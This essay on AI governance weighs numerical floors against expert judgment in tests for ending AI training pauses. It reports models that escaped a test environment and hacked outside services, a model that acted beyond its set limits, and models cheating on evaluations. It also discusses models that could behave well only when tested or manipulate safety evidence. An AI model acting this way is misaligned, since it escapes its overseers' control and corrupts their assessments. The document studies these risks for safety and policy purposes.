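# Combining numerical floors with expert judgment in tests for ending an AI training pause

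## What a test for ending an AI training pause has to decide

An AI training pause is a halt to training AI systems above some limit, such as a cap on computing power or a level of dangerous capability. A company can adopt one voluntarily, or a law or treaty could impose one on a whole industry. Someone must later decide whether training may restart. A resumption test consists of the conditions for restarting and the procedure for judging whether they have been met. It can rest on measurements, expert findings, or both.

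OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes one restart decision. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for long stretches, but withdrew access after the model repeatedly acted outside its set limits in ways that existing tests had not captured. The company then built new tests from the failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole working session instead of judging one action at a time. Before restoring limited access, it replayed "a small set" of the earlier situations with the new safeguards switched on.

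OpenAI measured how many of the model's unwanted actions the safeguards caught. It reported "considerably more" than before but gave no count of situations, actions or catches, so nobody outside the company can work out a rate. OpenAI added in a footnote that a replayed session may not go the same way twice, because the model behaves partly at random and the company could not rebuild each environment perfectly. The rest of the assessment depended on judgment. Someone graded the actions that slipped through and found all of them "low-severity". OpenAI published three examples, and a stricter grader might have disagreed about two: in one, the model explored computing resources outside its task without good reason, and in the other, a disruptive command did no harm because it timed out. The company wrote that "we concluded" limited access could return. It named no person or committee who reached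 this conclusion, and it had published no standard that the safeguards had to pass. By the time the post appeared, the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention.

A numerical floor is a measured result that a developer must reach before anyone can consider resumption. OpenAI would have set one if it had announced in advance that the safeguards must catch, say, 95 percent of the replayed actions. An expert determination is a recorded finding by named experts that resuming is, or is not, safe enough. OpenAI had a measurement but no floor, and it did not name who made its judgment.

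A resumption test can wrongly restart training when it is not safe (false resumption) or keep the pause when training would be safe (needless delay). The harm from false resumption may be hard to undo. Needless delay forgoes whatever the training would have produced, and a company that pauses alone also falls behind its rivals. Worry about falling behind was one reason for Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to roll back an earlier pause commitment, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts.

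### From internal use to training

The pause that OpenAI described in its July post stopped people from using a model but did not stop training, and further training was part of the remedy. Much of the same procedure applies to a training pause. A failure prompts a halt, the developer adds safeguards and tests them against what went wrong, and somebody decides whether to resume. But the model that OpenAI tested in its replays was nearly the same as the one its staff went back to using. A test before restarting a training run examines a model that the run will then change, so the evidence has to support a forecast about a system that does not exist yet.

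OpenAI and Anthropic both faced this harder version within weeks. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that staff also halted research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed each one to decide whether it could safely resume. The largest planned run stayed on hold until there was "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model behaves as its developers intend.

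That run restarted on August 28. The only reason OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives is that new safety and security requirements were in place. The post also reports a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident, in which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach off-limits targets in 56 percent of trials and the new model, Astra, never did. OpenAI offered this as evidence about Astra's alignment ahead of its release, but did not say what result would have kept the training run stopped.

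Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most had resumed by the end of August. Some stayed paused until people could review them by hand, and others until an updated automatic detector was ready. The post also describes an earlier episode that is the closest thing to a resumption test in the two companies' accounts. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for defects, and required staff to re-certify each repaired environment before it could enter another run. Still, some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have, in some cases because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

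Each company decided for itself, case by case. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards. Adler welcomed the pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading companies instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". His objection applies at least as strongly to ad hoc decisions to resume training, because the commercial pressure remains after the alarm that prompted the pause has faded.

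### A threshold for stopping and a threshold for restarting

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a scheme with a separate restart step. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses training of that model and similar ones, and other developers do the same once notified. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds precautions. Work resumes only when the model reaches a "safety threshold", which is separate from the "danger threshold" that set off the pause.

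Alaga and Schuett call the danger and safety thresholds "essentially two sides of the same coin", but they suggest making the safety threshold more demanding. To restart, a model may need to pass a harder and more varied set of tests than the set it failed. They argue this only briefly, but the rest of their scheme supplies a reason. Because a pause is so intrusive, they want the danger threshold to be crossed rarely, so falling just short of it does not show that a model is safe. They also warn, citing Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure), that developers can run tests in ways that keep a model on the right side of a threshold. This is a risk after a pause because the developer then knows exactly which threshold the model has to meet.

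Chance is another reason to set the restart line lower than the pause line. Suppose a developer pauses training when more than 5 in 1,000 test sessions contain a serious violation, and the model's true rate is exactly 5 in 1,000. If the restart line were the same, the unchanged model would pass a fresh test of 1,000 sessions about 62 percent of the time, so training could resume by luck. With a restart line of 1 in 1,000, the unchanged model would pass about 4 percent of the time.

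The burden of proof can differ between the thresholds too. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reports that, based on test results and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out" that Astra has reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. This doubt was enough to trigger stricter treatment. A restart rule based on the same principle would keep the pause in place whenever the evidence was unclear, which would mean more needless delay but fewer false resumptions.

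Alaga and Schuett do not put a number on the safety threshold. They expect the decision to require a holistic look at technical, social and organizational factors in each case, and they conclude that whoever decides "will likely need discretion". Who decides depends on the version of the scheme. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself, as in the 2026 pauses. Developers bound by a contract could decide collectively, though that may raise antitrust problems. In other versions, the decision could fall to a regulator or to an outside auditor shared by all the developers. Alaga and Schuett rank the voluntary version last and find the shared auditor especially promising. But they note that companies may hesitate to give one auditor that much power, "especially if the auditor has discretion", as they think it likely will need to.

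### Numbers for stopping, words for restarting

Critics of OpenAI's decision to restore access complain that companies' published safety frameworks contain numbers for when to stop but hardly any for when to restart. They make an exception for protecting a model's weights (the learned values that make it work) from theft, where graded security levels exist. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies and finds conditions for halting development in eight. The policies are vague about what ends a halt. Under Meta's policy, if nothing else would prevent a model from leading to a catastrophic outcome, development stops until the company has identified "adequate mitigations". Google DeepMind approves safeguards for deployment when the added likelihood of severe harm has fallen "to an acceptable level".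 An outsider can't tell from either phrase what evidence would be enough.

The complaint is right about the rules for restarting, but it gives the rules for stopping too much credit. Most of the thresholds that METR collected are also written in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's threshold at the time was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make weapons capable of mass casualties, and Microsoft called its own thresholds qualitative. METR singles out xAI and Magic as unusual for relying on quantitative benchmarks. The stopping rules do at least describe a capability that a tester can look for, which the word "adequate" in the restarting rules does not.

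OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* undertakes to explain how the company will "show externally that the safeguards are sufficient", and a passage that METR quotes calls for OpenAI to choose both a way to measure each safeguard's efficacy and "an efficacy threshold" for it. That threshold could serve as a numerical floor, but the critics object that OpenAI has published no number for it. They also call the rule for the Critical level circular, because it halts development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes.

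### Treaties that say how to leave but not when they are finished

Companies have not written the restart half of their rules, and the treaties reviewed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also lack criteria that, once met, would end them entirely. The paper covers eight cases. Four concern nuclear arms and missile defense: START, which cut strategic weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the later treaty banning nuclear weapons. The others are the Washington Naval Treaty on warships, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate, and the ozone accords signed in Vienna and Montreal. Their exit terms mostly regulate how a country can leave before the goal is reached. START, for example, ran for 15 years with an option to extend, and allowed withdrawal on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put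 a party's supreme interests in jeopardy.

Finke then asks what a good exit condition for an AI agreement would look like, assuming a cap on the computing power used in training, signed by the NATO states and China. There are four desiderata. Accuracy is whether the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when some parties work to satisfy it on paper and others work to keep the limits in place after they have stopped being needed. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom states keep to change their minds, and precedent is whether something similar has worked before. Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and rates seven types of condition:

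| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
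| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one author's qualitative grades, and they are sometimes inconsistent ("no exit condition" is rated low for precedent in the text but medium in the table). Still, every condition that scores high on verifiability scores medium or low on accuracy. A calendar date, for example, is easy to verify but has no connection with whether training has become safe. Only progress in preparedness, Finke's term for safety research together with society's ability to absorb the effects of AI, scores high on accuracy, and it is harder to verify and has little precedent.

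Experts could also help judge preparedness. Finke considers a council whose approval would relax the limits. The idea is related to the scientific consensus required by some draft treaties and by the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a public call for a ban. It is hard to decide what to ask the council. If it must estimate the overall chance of catastrophe, governments may reject its answer because they weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently, or because they are collectively more or less cautious than the experts. The council could settle narrower questions more easily, but it would also be more likely to get them wrong. Finke gives the example of a system that hired testers attacked for a cumulative 3,000 hours without any of them producing harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.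 The system would have met a numerical floor based on the first result, even though it failed under wider attack.

Finke recommends putting off writing the conditions. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would have to accept them, which guards against conditions that are too lax or too strict. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the arrangement by two years or end it. Any state could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

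A good reason for postponement is that five years under the limits would produce evidence that nobody has at the start. But postponement also leaves the central question open. Two cells in the table are unrated because nobody can grade the accuracy of a condition that does not exist. An extension also needs agreement, so if the parties deadlock over both the conditions and the extension, the limits appear to lapse without anyone having found that training is safe.

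### Three possible tests

Finke urges companies to develop their existing rules, which state necessary conditions for releasing a model, into sufficient conditions. The tests that a company, a legislature or a treaty body could choose for ending a pause also differ in whether they set necessary or sufficient conditions.

A test for ending a pause could rely on a numerical threshold alone. Training would restart once the safeguards caught a stated share of replayed failures, or once a model withstood a stated set of attacks. Outsiders could check the result, and no executive could quietly change the threshold. But meeting the threshold would then be sufficient as well as necessary, so training would restart even if the measurement had missed a danger.

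A test could rely on judgment alone, with measurements as evidence but no result that binds the decider. OpenAI restored access to its long-running model this way and, as far as its public accounts go, restarted its largest training run in August the same way. The people deciding can consider a failure that the test designers didn't anticipate, but they can also talk themselves into a restart, and nobody can show that they did without a published standard to compare the decision against.

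Or the test could require both. The experts would consider the case only after the developer had reached the floor, and the pause would end only if they then found that resuming is safe.

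## Requiring both a number and a judgment: the logic and the error rates

The combined test requires a developer to meet the numerical floor and get the experts' approval. The experts can't waive the floor, but they can refuse any developer, even one that clears it by a wide margin.

Other rules can use the same two inputs. Under a trigger, reaching the number is enough to restart. Under an either-or rule, a developer can restart if it reaches the number or the experts approve. A weighted score adds the inputs together, so a good result on one offsets a bad result on the other. Suppose the safeguards and the experts' view of the case are each scored out of 100, and the average has to reach 70. A developer with a perfect measurement would then need only 40 from the experts, who might give 40 to a restart they thought unwise.

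Averaging makes sense when both inputs are noisy measurements of the same quantity, because some of the noise cancels, but it makes less sense when they concern different dangers. Excellent protection against theft of a model's weights doesn't stop the model from sabotaging its overseers, and under the combined test a developer can't use strength in one area to make up for weakness in the other.

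### Approval in series and in parallel

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analyzed this kind of choice in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared organizations in which fallible evaluators can only approve or reject projects. In their "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if two evaluators approve it in turn. In their "polyarchy", either evaluator's approval is enough. If each evaluator approves a given project with probability *p*, the hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability 2*p* − *p*². The hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. Which does better depends on how many of the projects are bad and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

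The combined test is a hierarchy with two different gates, and the either-or rule is a polyarchy. Some invented figures show the effect. Say that an unsafe system passes the floor with probability 0.10 and the experts with probability 0.20, while a safe system passes them with probabilities 0.90 and 0.80. If the two gates make their errors independently, the rules perform like this:

| Rule | Unsafe systems that restart (false resumption) | Safe systems that stay paused (needless delay) |
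|---|---|---|
| Floor alone (a trigger) | 10% | 10% |
| Experts alone | 20% | 20% |
| Either one | 28% | 2% |
| Both | 2% | 28% |

Under the combined test, a system must pass both the numerical floor and the expert judgment. An unsafe system does so with probability 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, and a safe system with probability 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, which leaves 28 percent of safe systems waiting. The combined test and the either-or rule give different results only when a system passes one requirement and fails the other.

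Adding expert judgment to a numerical floor cuts the rate of false resumption by 8 percentage points and raises the rate of needless delay by 18. If a paused system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, the addition is worthwhile when a false resumption does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a needless delay. If four in five paused systems are safe, it must do more than 9 times as much. Someone who thinks a false resumption could be irreversible will easily accept that the harm exceeds either ratio, but someone who expects a less careful rival to train the same system during the delay may not.

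The 2 percent is the chance that an unsafe system gets through. The chance that a system that got through is unsafe also depends on how many candidates are unsafe. If half of all candidates are unsafe, about 2.7 percent of those that restart will be unsafe. If nine in ten are unsafe, which is possible soon after a serious failure, the share is 20 percent, even though the error rates of both gates are unchanged.

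The figures also cover a single application. A developer that can reapply after every refusal needs to succeed only once, so repeated attempts make a wrongful approval more likely, as the either-or rule does. An unsafe system with a 2 percent chance of passing each time has about an 18 percent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. A resumption test therefore needs a rule on how soon a developer may reapply and what new evidence it must bring.

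### What the second gate is worth

The 2 percent figure assumes that the test and the experts err independently, which is unlikely if the experts read the test results before they decide. The less independent evidence the experts use, the less the panel reduces false resumptions. If they rely on the score and approve 60 percent of the unsafe systems that pass the floor, the false resumption rate is 0.10 × 0.60, or 6 percent, three times the earlier figure. If they approve every system that passes, the rate is 10 percent, the same as with the floor alone.

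Because two gates cause so much delay, a test designer may want to loosen both, but the result depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose a looser floor passes 97 percent of safe systems and 20 percent of unsafe ones, and looser experts pass 90 percent and 30 percent. If the errors are independent, needless delay falls to about 13 percent and false resumption is still only 6 percent. But if the experts approve 60 percent of the unsafe systems that pass the looser floor, false resumption is 12 percent, so the designer has paid for a panel and ended up with a higher rate than the original floor would give without one.

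Experts can also reduce false resumption by more than they would if their errors were independent of the measurement's. If they know what the measurement is bad at detecting and look for it, they may reject nearly all of the unsafe systems that pass the measurement. A panel that approved only 5 percent of those systems would bring false resumption down to 0.5 percent. The experts need evidence that the developer's test did not produce to do this. Recording their views on specific questions before they saw the score would also help, though under the combined test they will know at the final stage that the developer has reached the floor.

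Outside reviewers of Anthropic have had very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's own internal report. They could find weak reasoning in it, but would have had trouble finding a failure the company had missed or left out. Their colleagues at METR had much more information for a second assessment, of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR takes donations but no payment for this work, although the AI companies it evaluates give it access and free use of their models.

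Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing that the law require evaluators embedded in AI companies with roughly the access of an employee. He writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. Evaluators who can look for themselves are the most likely source of evidence not chosen by the developer.

The experts may share a source of error with the numerical floor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, warns that advanced AI systems might come to do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test would improve its score and also mislead the people reading transcripts of the test, so both gates would fail together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already includes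 a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the report's misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it can't count as a separate gate.

### What to ask the experts

The expert half of the test needs a question, a standard of proof and a rule about who has to meet it.

The question put to experts can be broad. Finke's example is the likelihood of catastrophic harm, such as human extinction, over the next 25 years. An expert council would estimate it with the limits on training in place and again with them lifted. (As printed, Finke's rule would end the agreement if harm was substantially less likely with the limits in place, but Finke must have meant the opposite.) A broad forecast covers everything that matters, including dangers that no test measures. But nobody can check a 25-year forecast in time to learn which experts forecast well, and two experts who give the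 same figure may have different dangers in mind.

Finke suggests giving the council the narrower task of judging whether researchers have solved each problem on a published list, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Together, the solutions would provide a foundation for safe development. Other candidate requirements are a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain from its internal workings, and a plan from each government for sudden job losses. Finke does not consider any of these enough by itself, so someone must still judge whether the narrow answers show that training is safe.

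Anthropic's August report divides its case about misaligned models into eight claims, among them that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and then gives an overall assessment. Dividing the case helps critics identify which claims to dispute, but it can make the case look stronger than it is. If a conclusion needed eight independent claims to be true and the experts were 95 percent sure of each, they should be only about 66 percent sure of the conclusion. Anthropic's claims don't combine this simply, because some describe protections that would matter only if others turned out false. Even so, a panel that approved each claim separately could approve the whole case without anyone having judged it as a whole. One of the eight claims, that the company's list of threats is sufficient, is itself a broad judgment presented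 as a narrow one.

The burden of proof decides what happens when the experts are undecided. Suppose they judge a safe system to be safe 80 percent of the time and unsafe 5 percent of the time, and are undecided the other 15 percent. They judge an unsafe system to be safe 20 percent of the time and unsafe 50 percent of the time, and are undecided the other 30 percent. If the developer carries the burden, the pause continues when the experts are undecided, which gives the table's rates of 2 percent for false resumption and 28 percent for needless delay. If opponents of a restart carry it, the same expert judgments let training resume in the undecided cases, so false resumption rises to 5 percent and needless delay falls to 14.5 percent.

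### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's policy puts the burden on the developer, recommending that it "make a strong argument" for each listed dangerous capability that catastrophic harm will not follow. For models that could help amateurs build chemical or biological weapons, the argument has to show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For models that could automate AI research, the argument must also cover the company's own staff, including its chief executive, and attackers backed by top-tier states. The text comes from version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2.

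The policy does not define "strong" or attach a probability to it, and it concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". This vagueness follows from a choice Anthropic made over several versions of the policy. In October 2024, it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from a dangerous capability, because predefined tests could miss new risks or raise alarms too early. In 2026, it stopped listing the controls that future models would need, having found such lists "overly rigid". The drawback was apparent in February of that year, when the company wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

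In one scenario, the standard commits Anthropic to delay. If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This resembles a resumption test that requires expert judgment but has no numerical floor. But the delay also ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and losing a lead has no bearing on whether the model is safe.

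A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which combines a number and a judgment. One way to cross it has three conditions. AI progress must be running, or be expected to run, twice as fast as it would without significant help from AI, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. Requiring several conditions before a restart makes a mistaken restart less likely, but requiring several before an alarm like this one makes the alarm less likely, so a developer that does both makes it harder to pause as well as to resume.

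The question of whether the threshold had been met arose in autumn 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how narrow the margin was. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. On November 10, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models. More careful measurement could not have settled the matter, because the decision depended on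 a forecast and a view about causes. The determination does not start the delay by itself, since the delay also requires clear evidence about competitors.

Under the policy, outside experts review some risk reports but do not make the final decision. When a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, at least one external reviewer must receive a nearly complete copy. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, approves them. The company asks for public comments within 30 days on the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements and whether the redactions were justified. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make "the ultimate determination" about whether the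 assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the trust must also approve if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already creating the danger.

A reviewer can object without having the power to stop anything. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The objection affected the report itself, as METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. Such a review does not count as a second required approval when calculating error rates, because the decision still belongs to others. It gives them evidence and can embarrass them if they ignore it, but that pressure is limited when the public cannot see the grounds for the objection.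 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could help other developers move faster.

Some critics doubt that reviewers with a veto would do much better. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers requiring a company to halt development if outside auditors find its safety argument unconvincing. He argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If he is right, honest auditors would reject almost everything, and the rate of needless delay for safe systems would be close to 100 percent. He expects commercial pressure to make auditors too lenient instead, so that companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of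 approval". If that pressure led experts to approve 70 percent of the unsafe systems that passed the floor, false resumption in the example above would be 7 percent, compared with 10 percent without experts.

Westover's preferred stopgaps, such as a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, avoid the judgment because they don't depend on whether a particular model is safe. That works for slowing down, but it provides no test for when to lift the cap. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that a government should be able to block training even though this requires judgment. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland replies that contested calls seem unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, but that it is still better for governments to make them than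 to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

### The Federal Reserve's 6.5 percent threshold

The US Federal Reserve has tried using a number to permit a decision without forcing it. In December 2012, with unemployment at 7.7 percent, its rate-setting committee announced that it expected to keep interest rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent. The guidance also applied only while the committee's inflation forecast for one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5 percent and the public's long-term inflation expectations remained stable. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, stressed that these were thresholds, not triggers. Once unemployment reached 6.5 percent, the committee would consider raising rates but might well decide to wait.

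Unemployment fell faster than the committee had forecast. The committee had described the threshold as consistent with its earlier guidance that interest rates would stay low until at least mid-2015, but unemployment was down to 7.0 percent by November 2013. Part of the decline came from people leaving the labor force, which lowers the unemployment rate without anyone finding work, and inflation was still below the Fed's 2 percent target. In December 2013, the committee added that it would probably keep interest rates near zero "well past the time" that unemployment dropped below 6.5 percent. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7 percent, it removed the number and said it would look at a wide range of information on jobs, inflation and financial conditions.

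Unemployment fell below 6.5 percent the next month, but the committee did not raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was about 5 percent. A trigger would have forced an increase about twenty months earlier, based on a number that had improved partly for the wrong reason. The threshold worked in this respect because it left the committee free not to raise rates.

But the committee dropped the threshold before it was reached. The same committee had written the threshold, judged the economy and held the power to rewrite the rule, and it used that power as soon as the threshold was close enough to matter. Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Minneapolis Fed, voted against the March change, arguing that the new wording weakened the credibility of the commitment to bring inflation back to target and created uncertainty about policy. That uncertainty showed the same day. The new statement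 said that rates would stay low for a "considerable time" after the Fed stopped buying bonds, and when reporters asked Janet Yellen, the new chair, what that meant, she suggested around six months. Markets fell as investors, no longer having the old threshold, seized on her figure, which the committee had never adopted.

The Fed's committee removed a floor that it was about to reach because it didn't want others to mistake the floor for a trigger. An AI developer would be tempted to remove a floor that it could not reach, which is more dangerous. The Fed's experience shows how easily a body can do either when it both applies a number and has the power to change it.

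### Banks that had the capital and still failed

The Fed also ran a test that required both a number and a judgment, and in this one it used its power to refuse. Its annual Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review, which began in 2011, examined whether large banks could survive a severe recession. The Fed projected each bank's losses and checked whether its capital would stay above set minimums. For several years, one of these was a 5 percent ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets. Examiners separately judged whether the bank could identify its risks, forecast its own losses and keep control of its models. The Fed could object to a bank's capital plan on either ground, and an objection generally stopped the bank from increasing its dividends and share buybacks.

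Several banks met the minimums but failed on the judgment. BB&T did so in 2013 because of weaknesses in its planning process. In 2014, the Fed objected to five banks' plans, though only Zions had fallen short on capital. The other four were Citigroup and the US units of HSBC, Royal Bank of Scotland and Santander. Examiners found that Citigroup could not adequately project revenue and losses for important parts of its global business, and that it had not fixed problems they had pointed out before. At Santander, they found deficiencies throughout, from governance to risk management. Santander failed again in 2015 and 2016, along with a US unit of Deutsche Bank. Deutsche Bank's US holding company failed in 2018 over its data, controls and forecasting assumptions.

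The capital figures came mainly from the Fed's models, while the examiners based their judgment on separate evidence about how well each bank could assess its own condition. The Deutsche Bank unit that failed in 2015 had one of the highest capital ratios of any bank in the test, so it would easily have passed under a weighted score. From 2015 to 2018, the Fed based every objection on the examiners' judgment and none on a missed capital minimum. The minimums were easy to meet because the Fed showed banks their preliminary results and let them scale back their planned payouts once before it decided.

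Nobody can count how many of the objections were needless, because none of the refused banks faced the recession in its scenario that year. Banks complained that the standards were opaque and subjective and that a public failure did lasting damage to their reputations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that the Fed had not disclosed enough about how it reached its qualitative decisions. In 2017, the Treasury recommended that the Fed stop objecting on qualitative grounds alone.

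The Fed exempted smaller and simpler banks from the qualitative objection in 2017 and most of the remaining ones in 2019. Its main reason was that banks had become much better at planning their capital. Randal Quarles, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had argued in 2018 that examiners could deal with remaining weaknesses through ordinary supervision, without a public verdict. Defenders of the objection argued that banks had invested in planning because a public refusal would block their payouts, and that they might invest less once the threat was gone. Daniel Tarullo, who had led the Fed's work on supervision when the stress tests took shape, warned in 2019 that the Fed's changes risked weakening the tests. Examiners still assess how banks plan their capital, but their findings are confidential, so the public no longer learns when a bank has enough capital but examiners judge its planning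 inadequate.

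## What a numerical floor for AI safety can measure and prove

Bank supervisors could set a floor for capital because they already knew how to measure it, but AI developers have no agreed measure of safety. A floor for ending a training pause could use the rate at which a model takes harmful or unauthorized actions, or the number of hours its safeguards withstand attempts to break them. It could also use the share of planted faults that auditors find, the level of security around the model's weights, or an estimated probability of catastrophe.

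### Five candidate quantities

The rate of harmful actions is the most direct of these. Testers run the model through many tasks, and it meets the floor if the share of runs containing a violation is at or below a stated maximum. The result shows how often the model misbehaved in those tasks, excluding violations that nobody noticed. A deleted file and an attempted theft of weights count equally unless someone grades their severity.

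UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI models, used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. The institute refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples people had found by hand, but it still treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) builds detectable ways to cheat into computer tasks, so that software can register when a model uses one without relying on an AI monitor. This makes the count reliable for the planted ways to cheat but not for others a model might invent.

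Resistance to adversarial testers shows how hard a model is to misuse, but the result depends on who the testers are. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of a security startup's tests, includes a competition in November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models. About 2.8 percent of the attempts worked. Roughly one in four participants (1,179) broke any safeguards, so the wrong testers could spend a thousand hours and find nothing. Against the most resistant model, 0.3 percent of attempts worked. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Resistance to attackers also doesn't show what a model will do when nobody is attacking it.

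Planting known faults in a model can measure how well auditors find them. Software engineers have long used this method to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. If they plant 100 faults and testers find 90 of them along with 18 real ones, the testers have probably found about 90 percent of the real ones too, which leaves about two. The estimate assumes that planted and real faults are equally hard to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could only query the model, without access to its weights or training data. A high detection rate is good evidence that an audit can find faults of the planted kind, but a fault that arises by accident in training may be harder to recognize.

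A security level measures how well a developer protects a model's weights from theft. The research organization RAND defines five levels, and Anthropic expects that models able to automate AI research would need roughly the fourth. The level doesn't measure what the model itself might do, and its definition can change. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its "ASL-3" security standard to a model, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, more likely through jailbreaks than theft. That may be right, but a floor that required only "ASL-3 security" would have become easier to meet without any change to its wording.

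An estimated probability of catastrophe combines all these dangers in one number. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider limits on estimated risk more principled than limits on capability, because risk limits directly set how much risk is too much. But they find AI risk extremely hard to estimate, and they warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend that such limits inform decisions but not determine them.

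### How many clean trials a floor needs

If a model fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* trials without a failure is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. That value is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

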